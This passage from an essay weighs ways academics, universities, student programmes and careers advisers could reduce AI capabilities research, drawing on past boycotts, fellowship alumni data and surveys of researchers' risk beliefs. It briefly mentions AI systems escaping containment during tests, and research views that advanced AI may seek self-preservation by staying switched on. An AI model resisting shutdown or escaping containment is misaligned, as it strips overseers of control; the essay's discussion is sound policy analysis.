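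KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He promised it would do no research that violated human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh and the others called off the boycott less than a week after it began.

The boycott's effect on KAIST is harder to judge. The university kept the centre and its partner, and the boycotters had no right to inspect the work. If Shin was telling the truth about KAIST's intentions, the boycott stopped no research. But it did get the university to state a limit in public, which its staff and foreign partners could quote if the university later broke it.

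### Why general AI research is harder to boycott

Both groups chose a target that signers could easily recognise. A boycott of capabilities work would have to cover research that many people do in many places.

| | Star Wars pledge | KAIST boycott | Boycott of capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signers refuse | Money from one programme | Contact with one university | A kind of research, whoever pays for it |
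| What they want | Congress to abandon the programme | A promise from the university's president | Restraint by many companies and countries |
| What they give up | One source of grants | Visits and joint projects | For many, their own speciality |

A physicist could tell whether a grant broke the Star Wars pledge by looking at who was paying, so the organisers didn't have to classify research, which would have been difficult. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell who used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. The pledge allowed the same research with National Science Foundation money. AI academics could similarly pledge to refuse money from named frontier companies. This would be easy to keep and to check, but signers could still advance capabilities with public grants.

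The physicists also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because most of them thought the planned shield wouldn't work. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel prizewinner at Harvard, told Physics Today that physicists saw talk of a foolproof defence as an insult more to their scientific judgement than to their morals. It is fairly easy to stay out of a project you expect to fail. Capabilities research is succeeding, so a student who refuses to do it may be giving up the most exciting work in the field as well as the best pay.

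The KAIST boycott was easier because one person could end it with a promise, and the university gave up almost nothing, since nobody there had to stop doing AI research in general. The boycotters' demand was also narrow enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign. The closest equivalent for frontier AI might be a refusal to work with a named company until it lets outside experts test its models. That could change how the company behaves, but it would barely change the amount of capabilities research.

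### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A university can make researchers think about the possible harms of their work before it funds them, without banning any topic. Most American universities have boards that review experiments on people to protect the participants, but under federal rules these boards aren't supposed to weigh the long-range effects that the resulting knowledge might have on society.

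In 2020 Stanford started an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. It first covered grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. Each applicant writes a short statement about the risks the project could pose to society and how the team will reduce them. A panel of professors from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes or suggest other precautions. The institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

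The panel considered 41 proposals in that first year. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the research would affect, misuse of the results, and data that represented some groups badly. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers. Of the about 26 who answered, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all said they were willing to go through it again. Because so few people answered, the true share whose designs were influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent.

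These are good results for a scheme that takes little time, but the panel was not trying to slow AI. It eventually approved every project, which probably helps explain why researchers liked it. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts. A project can also change its design without changing its topic. The student who wants to halve the cost of training, for example, could satisfy such a panel by promising to study whether the smaller model treats social groups fairly.

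Stanford could adapt the review by asking how a project would likely affect general ability and putting someone on the panel who could judge the answer. It could then send back capabilities projects or refuse to fund them. If that happened often, researchers might be less willing to take part. They could also avoid the panel by finding other money, since the review covers only the grant programmes that have adopted it.

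### What academics are asking for now

Many academics have spoken out about AI since 2025, but hardly any of their public appeals ask colleagues to stop doing capabilities work. The most prominent appeal came on 16 September 2026, when 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the society, asked it to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

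The signers were alarmed by how quickly models had improved at mathematics. They wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open problems. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) that mathematicians could see this for themselves, so nobody could dismiss their concern as company hype. To protect their independence, the signers declared in *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter but could not sign it because of his work with the industry.

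The signers wanted the Royal Society to use its authority with the government and the media. They proposed no moratorium or plan for regulating AI, as Kovalenko (2026) notes in a Ukrainian summary of the appeal. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the appeal. On 29 October about 300 people attended a conference on mathematics in the age of AI at the society's London headquarters, and 700 more joined online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that a conference was what the signers wanted. A learned society can hold a conference without taking a position, but declaring an emergency would put pressure on its members to say what they were doing about it.

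Other appeals from mathematicians concern the health of their discipline. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, sets out what mathematicians, organisations and governments should do about AI in mathematical research. It asks companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh, but doesn't ask for a ban on AI. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said in September that there was a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

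In October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests. Companies would have to report every escape to it, and the reports would eventually become public. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the organisers also want more emphasis on safety research. A department could act on that request by hiring someone who works on containment.

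Dutch academics went further on company money, for quite different reasons. In June 2025 Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, asked universities to reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies. Their five formal demands were to:

- resist the introduction of AI into university software;
- ban students from using AI for assignments;
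- stop treating the industry's exaggerated claims as normal;
- protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in their teaching and research;
- keep scholarly discussion of AI free from conflicts of interest caused by industry funding.

None of these would stop a professor from advancing capabilities with public money. The Dutch academics worried about students losing skills and companies influencing universities, and they wrote that AI "technologies do not have the advertised capacities". The Royal Society's mathematicians raised the alarm fifteen months later because models were solving research problems. Both groups might support a university that turned down company money, but for different reasons, and they might disagree about what it should do next.

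The Michigan group also campaigns mainly against the use of AI on campus. More than 50 staff and graduate students attended its first workshop in November 2024, and some have met every month since. Its organisers say colleagues are hard to persuade. After they put up posters saying that AI was not inevitable, someone added mock posters saying the same about the internet. They also struggled to agree on what they were opposing. One member wanted to oppose only generative AI, because other kinds do useful things such as detecting cancer.

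At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the argument is about research partnerships with companies. In 2026 the engineering school opened a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta and four companies that make chips or the tools to design and manufacture them. Better chips make compute cheaper, so the hub could advance capabilities even if nobody there trains a large model. UCLA's computer science laboratories also work with companies such as Amazon.

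In the Daily Bruin column *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), student columnist Amelia Zai asked researchers who partner with AI companies to weigh the benefits and harms of their work and not let ambition blind them to the risks, but she did not ask UCLA to end any partnership. William Chang, a doctoral student who founded a machine-learning group on campus, gave the familiar objection that if OpenAI doesn't build the next chatbot, somebody else will. Lucy Avetisyan, who helps lead the university's AI committee, said the field needs people who can both build AI systems and question them. A researcher could agree with all three and continue the same work.

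### Academic freedom

Any stronger measure would meet the objection that professors should be free to choose what they study. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, raised this objection to the Star Wars pledge, though he shared the signers' concern about the programme. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics are right to judge one another's work on its merits, but that they damage the university if they also judge which causes are just and press colleagues, even informally, to choose their research accordingly.

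This freedom makes practical sense because specialists usually know more about their research than the administrators who might forbid it, and because a majority can be wrong. If a university banned capabilities work because most of its staff feared AI, it could later ban safety work because most of them thought it was a distraction. The Star Wars critics relied on the same principle. In a statement quoted by Physics Today in 1985, one university argued that the freedom that lets professors take public positions also lets them choose their research, as long as they are free to publish the results.

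The usual reply is that departments already decide what to support. When they hire a robotics specialist, they turn down specialists in other subjects, and when they require a statistics course, they leave something else out. Nobody has a right to a post, a doctoral student or a laboratory for whatever topic they like. Departments could therefore appoint more people in safety and fewer in capabilities without violating anyone's freedom. Outside funders also influence what professors study, as Hicks did when he suggested that critics of the Pentagon shouldn't receive its money. If departments made no choices, whoever had the most to spend would often decide what professors study.

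This reply justifies a department in declining to support capabilities work, but it is a weaker justification for a ban. A professor with a permanent post and outside funding needs only the department's permission, and refusing it would restrict the professor's research. Cornell's ban on secret research was easier to defend because it applied to every subject equally. Universities also forbid some experiments on people and animals, whoever pays for them, but they have rules and long experience to guide those decisions. In banning AI capabilities work, they would be relying on a forecast that many competent specialists dispute.

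Universities have sometimes compromised over funding from an industry that many staff consider harmful. In 2007 the University of California's governing board declined to ban research funding from tobacco companies and instead required a special scientific review of proposals for it. Reviewing proposals for grants from frontier AI companies in the same way would give critics a chance to object but not the power to decide alone. It would also slow some applications and embarrass a few applicants.

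Students have less freedom than professors, and a supervisor can limit it further by refusing all capabilities work or by needing students to deliver results for a company. Departments could protect students from both by publishing each group's funding and its policy on capabilities work before applicants choose, and by letting students change supervisor without losing their stipend. Students who came to regret working on capabilities could then switch to other research and stay at the university.

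## What can schools, student programmes and student groups do?

Many students have chosen a research direction before a doctoral supervisor can suggest one. They may have entered a competition at school, spent a summer in a laboratory, or asked a careers adviser where to apply. The organisers and advisers involved have less money than a foundation and can't forbid research. But they meet students when changing direction is easiest, and some of their programmes lead to a research job within months.

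### Schools and summer research

School AI lessons reach all pupils, most of whom will never do research, so changing the content makes more sense than cancelling the lessons. A course that teaches pupils to use a chatbot could also teach them how chatbots fail and why scientists disagree about the dangers of stronger ones.

Competitions reach fewer pupils, but a larger share of them will become researchers. At the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2024, national teams of secondary-school pupils solve machine-learning problems. Such contests usually reward the best score on a task, and capabilities researchers measure progress the same way. The organisers could add problems in which the winner is whoever finds the most ways to make a model misbehave. Talented teenagers might then see safety work as hard and prestigious, though nobody knows whether this would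 affect their careers.

Undergraduates often first try research in a summer placement with a professor, which the National Science Foundation and many universities pay for. Professors mostly choose students with good marks and put them to work on whatever their research group is doing. The student leaves with a reference, and often with an idea of which doctorate to apply for. A university could offer more safety projects without asking anyone to commit for more than a summer.

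### Student groups

Student AI-safety groups hold discussions, invite speakers and teach introductory courses. Oxford's group also advertised a two-week bootcamp for summer 2026, with one stream on technical research and another for people who want other jobs in AI safety, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Bootcamp Oxford offers technical and generalist tracks*. Larger programmes recruit from the groups. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps of about nine days, looks for applicants who have taken a first step into the subject, such as taking a university course or attending a local group's events.

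Student groups are usually open to anyone, but most people who join are already interested. Members of an AI-safety society were probably not planning careers in capabilities research, so a group that wanted to redirect future capabilities researchers would have to seek them out, for example by holding a debate with the university's machine-learning society. The group could also give blunter advice about employers than a careers office that depends on those employers to fill its fairs.

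### Mentored programmes

MATS is the best-known programme that trains people for AI safety research. Each fellow spends twelve weeks on a project with an experienced mentor, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS provides a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 of compute. The compute alone is worth more than a Future of Life Institute doctoral fellow gets for research costs in five years.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made about 120 offers. A language model filtered out the weakest applications, and AI graders scored the rest. For experimental research, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The score does not measure whether the applicant will still be doing safety work in three years. However, applicants describe their motivation at the start, and mentors, who rank the finalists, can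 take it into account.

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills safety researchers need. Participants build a language model from scratch, learn interpretability methods, practise reinforcement learning (including RLHF) and design tests for models. The spring 2026 round drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished the course. ARENA gives applicants' intentions more weight than MATS's formula does. One of its two main selection criteria is how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety "rather than general AI development", since the course's lessons are useful for both.

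Longterm Wiki describes SPAR, another mentored research programme, as remote and part-time, so students can fit it around a degree. Such programmes accept around 20 per cent of applicants, compared with 3 to 10 per cent for the selective full-time ones, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

### Where the participants go

MATS says about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It explains in another notice that the figure covers people who graduated before 2025. The figure doesn't separate alumni in company safety teams from those in non-profits, or show what the other 20 per cent are doing.

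In an earlier, more detailed survey in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46 per cent of those in its first four programmes. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities, though two more gave that answer after the analysis was done. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety.

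More than half the alumni didn't reply to the survey, and those who had joined a capabilities team may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it. A member of MATS's staff has since said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent work in safety, about 10 per cent would work in capabilities, seven times the survey's figure.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the widest count, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS. The share still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure, and most of those who were worked for non-profits. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Clay had no formal definition of safety work, relied partly on AI tools, and could find only people who mentioned their fellowship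 on LinkedIn.

| Figures | People covered | Safety work | Capabilities work | Frontier company, outside safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 who replied | 78% | 1.4% | — |
| MATS, more recent | Graduates before 2025 | 80% | about 10%, if the eight-to-one ratio applies | — |
| Clay, nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | similar to MATS | — | 4.5% |

The last two columns measure different things. The final column would include a lawyer at OpenAI who does no capabilities work, but not a start-up researcher who does capabilities work by making training cheaper. ARENA surveyed its 2026 participants when they had only just finished. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, another six were being considered for one, and eight more were applying.

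### Do the programmes feed the companies?

Critics have long accused these programmes of training people who end up making AI more capable. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) said this was a real concern, and so was having more aspiring safety researchers than jobs for them.

Defenders reply with arithmetic much like Linch's. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, capabilities research grows by 5 per cent and safety research by 50 per cent. The MATS staff member who gave the eight-to-one ratio thought a programme might break even if it produced a hundred capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, though ten to one was also a reasonable guess. Even the less favourable alumni figures show far fewer than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

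The arithmetic depends on the safety work being useful. One critic argues that many fellows learn to make today's models behave well, which helps companies sell them, and that this may never lead to a way of controlling systems much smarter than people. If that is right, some of the 80 per cent are advancing capabilities through their safety work, as the researchers who developed RLHF did. For anyone whose main aim is delay, the 50 per cent increase in safety research is irrelevant, and a programme that adds even one person to a pretraining team sets that aim back slightly.

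It is also unclear how many fellows the programmes divert from other careers. All six ARENA participants with jobs lined up had their offers before the course began, and eight of the 26 participants came from safety work or another fellowship. ARENA advertises mainly where people interested in safety will see it. This keeps out people who only want a free machine learning course, but it also means ARENA reaches few people who were heading for capabilities work.

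Two comments in MATS's 2024 survey show how different the effects can be. One person had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, which looks like diversion. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 per cent sure the change was for the better.

AI companies are closely involved in MATS. Its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and according to cleverhack's guide, it "frequently converts into lab roles". In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of them from AI companies, about the skills they wanted. Asking employers what they need is sensible, but if a programme's success is measured by how many alumni find jobs, it will tend to serve the employers who are hiring most.

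MATS also offers an alternative to a company job. Its residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six months to two years of independent safety research, and takes up to 30 people annually. Most universities would struggle to pay someone so junior as much. MATS could go further by asking fellows for a promise like the Future of Life Institute's, though its company mentors might then leave. It could more easily publish, for each intake, how many alumni work at each frontier company and on what kind of team. Both sides of the separate debate over whether cautious people should take those jobs at all need these figures.

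### The student pledge against Palantir

Students can also organise a career boycott, which is a public pledge not to work for a named employer or industry. In September 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 American universities signed one against Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software helped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plan arrests. They promised not to apply for jobs at Palantir, interview there or accept an offer "while the company is engaged in the business of deportation", according to VICE News' *College Kids Are Vowing Not to Work for Palantir*. They were following the example of students in the 1960s who, as OnLabor notes, targeted recruiters for Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the war in Vietnam.

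The pledge later passed 3,000 signatures at more than 35 campuses, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students vs ICE*. The signers were still a small share of students. According to *Students at Harvard, Berkeley, etc.: We won't work for Palantir*, an article from the conservative news site Campus Reform, a spokesman for the University of California, Berkeley, said that 200 of its 42,000 students had signed.

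Conferences were easier to persuade than universities. Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE* lists three that dropped Palantir as a sponsor in 2019, including the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest conference for women in technology. Duke University kept letting the company recruit on campus. Campus Reform's *Duke students sign pledge not to apply for jobs at Palantir* reports that Duke's engineering dean called the immigration policies that Palantir's software helped to enforce "deeply disturbing", but said no group should decide for everyone which companies were acceptable.

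No one seems to have published a measurement of how the pledge affected Palantir's recruitment. The pledge didn't end the work. By May 2025 Palantir employed 4,000 people and was helping the Trump administration speed up deportations, and its share price had more than tripled since the election, according to GBH's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025).

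Palantir's size helps explain this. If it replaced a quarter of its staff every year with new graduates, it would need 1,000, equal to about 2 per cent of the computing bachelor's degrees the Computing Research Association counted in 2025. A pledge could leave a company of that size short of recruits only if nearly all the students it wanted signed. Frontier companies also need few people, but they are much more selective, so losing a few dozen of the best doctoral graduates might hurt them more than thousands of pledge signatures hurt Palantir.

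### Careers offices and Fossil Free Careers

The British campaign Fossil Free Careers targets universities instead of students. People & Planet, the student charity that runs it, wants careers services to end their recruitment ties with oil, gas and mining companies. Green's *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution*, an article by one of the campaign's staff, reports that Birkbeck was the first to agree, in September 2022. People & Planet's *Fossil Free Careers* has since listed 18 universities with 193,520 students, about 7 per cent of all students in Britain.

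Those figures count the students a policy covers, not how many took a different job because of it. A Birkbeck student can still apply to an oil company online. Universities can also reverse these policies. Montague (2026) reported in *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab* that in the summer of 2026 Swansea University dropped its promise to keep fossil fuel companies out of careers fairs, although it kept its ban on tobacco companies.

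A careers office that did the same to frontier AI companies would also shut out their safety teams. This would most harm students who have no other way to meet these employers, since those with a well-connected supervisor don't need a careers fair. The office could instead require companies to say in each advertisement whether a post involves capabilities work, so that students at least know what they are applying for. It could also invite safety institutes and university groups to the same fair at no charge.

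### Student protest against AI

In 2024 more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged to refuse jobs at Google and Amazon over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, according to Engadget's *More than 1,000 students pledge not to work at Google and Amazon*. They came from more than 120 universities, an average of about nine from each, Wullman reported in *US students say they won't work at Google, Amazon*. This is the closest precedent for a pledge against working for AI companies because of the dangers of AI. No such pledge of comparable size seems to have formed in 2025 or 2026.

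Students have protested against AI development itself, though without giving up any jobs. On 20 October 2026 a group called Irreplaceable held a national walkout for a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed about twenty campuses, including MIT, where many future AI researchers study. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that the Boston organisers planned speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy and the environment as well as public safety.

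Students can be angry about AI without wanting to slow it. In the spring of 2026, graduating students booed several speakers who praised AI, including Eric Schmidt at the University of Arizona. In June, dozens walked out when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at Stanford, some with signs accusing Google of helping immigration officers with surveillance. According to Seol (2026), a Korean report on the protests, the American news site Axios thought young people were less opposed to AI itself than afraid of being left behind. In a poll by Axios and Harris, 42 per cent of Generation Z expected AI to harm their job prospects and pay, compared with 33 per cent of millennials.

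A student who boos because AI has made jobs scarce may still gladly take a job at OpenAI. Fear about jobs has helped to reduce computing enrolment, but it doesn't give those who still enrol a reason to avoid capabilities work. A campaigner who wants students to refuse that work would have to give them a reason they would still find convincing when offered a good job.

### The career advice students get

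The non-profit 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, and has made AI its main subject. Its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* recommends careers in technical safety research, policy, information security, grantmaking and advocacy, among others. Some of these paths need no machine learning, but nearly all of the advice is redirection towards work on AI's risks. It also suggests becoming an expert in AI hardware.

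Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist who did early work on the models behind AI image generators, gave different advice at Stanford in June 2026. A gifted graduate student had told Sohl-Dickstein that artificial general intelligence might arrive within three years. Minutes later, the student described a plan to finish the doctorate, take a postdoctoral post and then apply for professorships. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student couldn't sensibly believe the forecast and also follow the plan, according to Huxiu's abridged Chinese transcript (2026). After a researcher spends two years on a problem, someone may be able to beat the result with one request to a new model.

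Sohl-Dickstein therefore recommended work that gains from growing compute, including the use of AI in science, research into how models work, and AI safety, which he thought got too few resources for its importance. He also told the audience that their choice of topic and employer, and whether they made their ethical views public, could affect how AI develops, which is close to what campaigners believe. But he added that research could be unexpectedly valuable if it improved with more compute and even helped to advance AI, which describes capabilities work. A student could follow his advice by joining either a safety group or a pretraining team.

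Both sources assume that the student will stay close to AI. Neither covers leaving the field in much detail, though that would be the most direct way to reduce the number of researchers. An adviser who thinks leaving is right for some people could mention it without recommending it to everyone.

### What is fair to ask of pupils and students

School pupils have to attend lessons and depend on their teachers for marks, so it would be wrong to ask them in class to sign a pledge or give up a career in AI. A teacher can fairly explain the dangers some scientists see in AI, why others doubt those dangers, and what AI might do for medicine, though some pupils will still want to build AI afterwards.

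University students are adults and can decide for themselves, but a boycott asks a much larger sacrifice of some than of others. At the salaries used earlier, a graduate who turns down $400,000 at a frontier company for $150,000 at a university gives up $250,000 a year. A graduate with debts may not be able to do that, and one from abroad may need a job offer to stay in the country. A history student can sign the same pledge and lose nothing. The people asking for the sacrifice are often more secure than those who would make it. Professors with permanent posts who want students to refuse a company's jobs should first refuse its grants themselves.

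Josie Mizen, who helps lead People & Planet's climate work, wrote that universities shouldn't send young people into an industry that has to shrink, and pointed to the closure of the blast furnaces at Port Talbot in Wales as a warning. The comparison with AI is imperfect because frontier companies are growing. But they are also trying to automate AI research, and careers advisers should tell students this before they spend five years training to do that research.

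Doctoral students could promise to turn down capabilities jobs once 500 others had signed the same pledge, so that nobody would sacrifice a career for a protest that few people noticed. The idea is adapted from *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal in which company employees would promise to walk away from their work only if a set number of people at every frontier company did the same. But a student who signed might have to keep the promise years later, perhaps with a family to support, and the companies could still hire people who hadn't signed.

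Students can also help without giving anything up. A student with two offers can accept either one and honestly tell the other company why they turned it down. Amodei's account of recruits who did this suggests that employers listen to people they wanted to hire.

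## Which arguments change researchers' minds, and do they change what researchers do?

A government can ban research without convincing researchers, but fellowship funders and pledge organisers have to persuade them, and persuasion may only partly succeed. One researcher may come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still want it soon, perhaps for its medical uses. Another may want the whole industry to slow down and still keep working to make training cheaper. Persuasion reduces capabilities work only if it changes what researchers do. Several large surveys have asked researchers what they believe, but hardly anyone has measured whether their work changes.

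### What researchers believe about the danger

The usual baseline is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. They asked, in several versions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent on most versions and 10 per cent on one.

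Critics thought the survey leaned towards alarm, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This could happen if worried people were more willing to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the team paid respondents so that people without strong views would take part too. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 per cent as well, which is hard to explain if campaigners were inflating the result.

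The median has been at least 5 per cent in every round since 2016. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the median stayed about the same.

In a larger survey, published in 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. In their own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answer the title question with "Our survey suggests not". More respondents mentioned problems of control or alignment than mentioned existential risk. But many people who fear extinction fear it because humans might lose control of AI, so the count depends on how one sorts the answers. A researcher could also put a 5 per cent chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, so the two surveys are compatible. Grace's is probably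 the better guide to the profession, since 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, compared with 4 per cent for O'Donovan's.

### Support for slowing down

O'Donovan's team also found that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

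Saying yes to the newer question takes a stronger view, because someone content with today's pace could oppose going as fast as possible without wanting to slow down. Opinion may therefore have shifted by more than the ten or so points between the two results, if the two groups of respondents were similar. That is a strong assumption, because a survey about slowing AI may attract people who already want to slow it.

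Support also depends on the measure proposed. More than a thousand company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures that would make companies more open about their work. Researchers who agree that something is dangerous may therefore agree only on remedies that don't stop anyone's research.

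### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and collected 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements appear here.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
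|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

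The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, so small differences aren't meaningful. The 77 per cent is weaker evidence of concern than it looks, because 43 per cent thought people overstate the risks. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, apparently thinking that researchers should take an interest in a danger they also consider exaggerated.

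Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some researchers see AI as a tool that people will be able to control and switch off. Others expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with its own drives, including self-preservation. People who saw AI as a tool generally wanted human-level AI sooner and knew less about safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

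There is weak evidence that teaching researchers the basic ideas of AI safety would change their minds. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

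A campaigner today would meet fewer people than Field did who raise the common objection that the whole subject is science fiction. An academic who attended a safety event in October 2026 writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently call beyond AI in the near future.

### Attempts to persuade researchers

Three people tried to persuade researchers directly in 2022 or earlier and published what they learned. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, presented standard arguments about its dangers, and recorded their objections. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

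That is a high figure for one conversation, but Gates had no comparison group. Some people may have changed their minds because of the news, since 2022 was an eventful year for AI, and others may have wanted to be polite about an interview they had agreed to give. The published counts of who accepted which argument are even less reliable, because one person did most of the sorting, without blinding, and nobody checked it systematically. A lasting effect on beliefs could also mean anything from a new interest in the subject to a decision to change career.

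Gates and Collin Burns then gave 28 randomly chosen authors from three machine-learning conferences a set of introductory texts and asked how much they liked and agreed with each. The researchers preferred texts written for people like them, which were usually by other machine-learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical. Essays by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, among the most direct about the risk of catastrophe, were less popular. Everyone read the texts in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the differences.

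A reader of the results pointed out that gentler texts may persuade more people but lead them to work that does little to prevent a catastrophe. Habryka's complaint about outreach in the style of machine-learning papers concerns the same trade-off.

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) gives the only estimate from these three efforts of how often talking to researchers changes what they do. Marius Hobbhahn had raised the subject with other academics throughout a master's degree and part of a doctorate, in private chats, at poster sessions and in talks. Academics seemed increasingly open to the arguments, and Hobbhahn recommended having many such conversations. Most people did nothing differently afterwards. Probably fewer than one in ten began to spread the message or changed their actions in a meaningful way, though this was more than Hobbhahn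 had expected. Nobody recorded the conversations systematically, so the estimate relies on Hobbhahn's memory, and it covers only people Hobbhahn happened to meet.

An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 colleagues over six years said that the framing mattered and often had to suit the listener's politics. This may explain some of the variation between accounts. A computer scientist who distrusts large companies and one who distrusts regulators might both be open to the case for caution, but for different reasons.

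Nobody seems to have repeated these studies since. The nearest thing to a replication is an experiment inside Field's survey, which is also the only one of these efforts to assign arguments at random. Each respondent read one of four short passages:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the problem of alignment;
- part of Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general;
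- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction, for comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which fits what Gates and Burns had found about texts by fellow researchers. Several objected to arguments that extrapolated a trend, and one dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Concern about AI rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings respondents liked more had much the same effect as the others.

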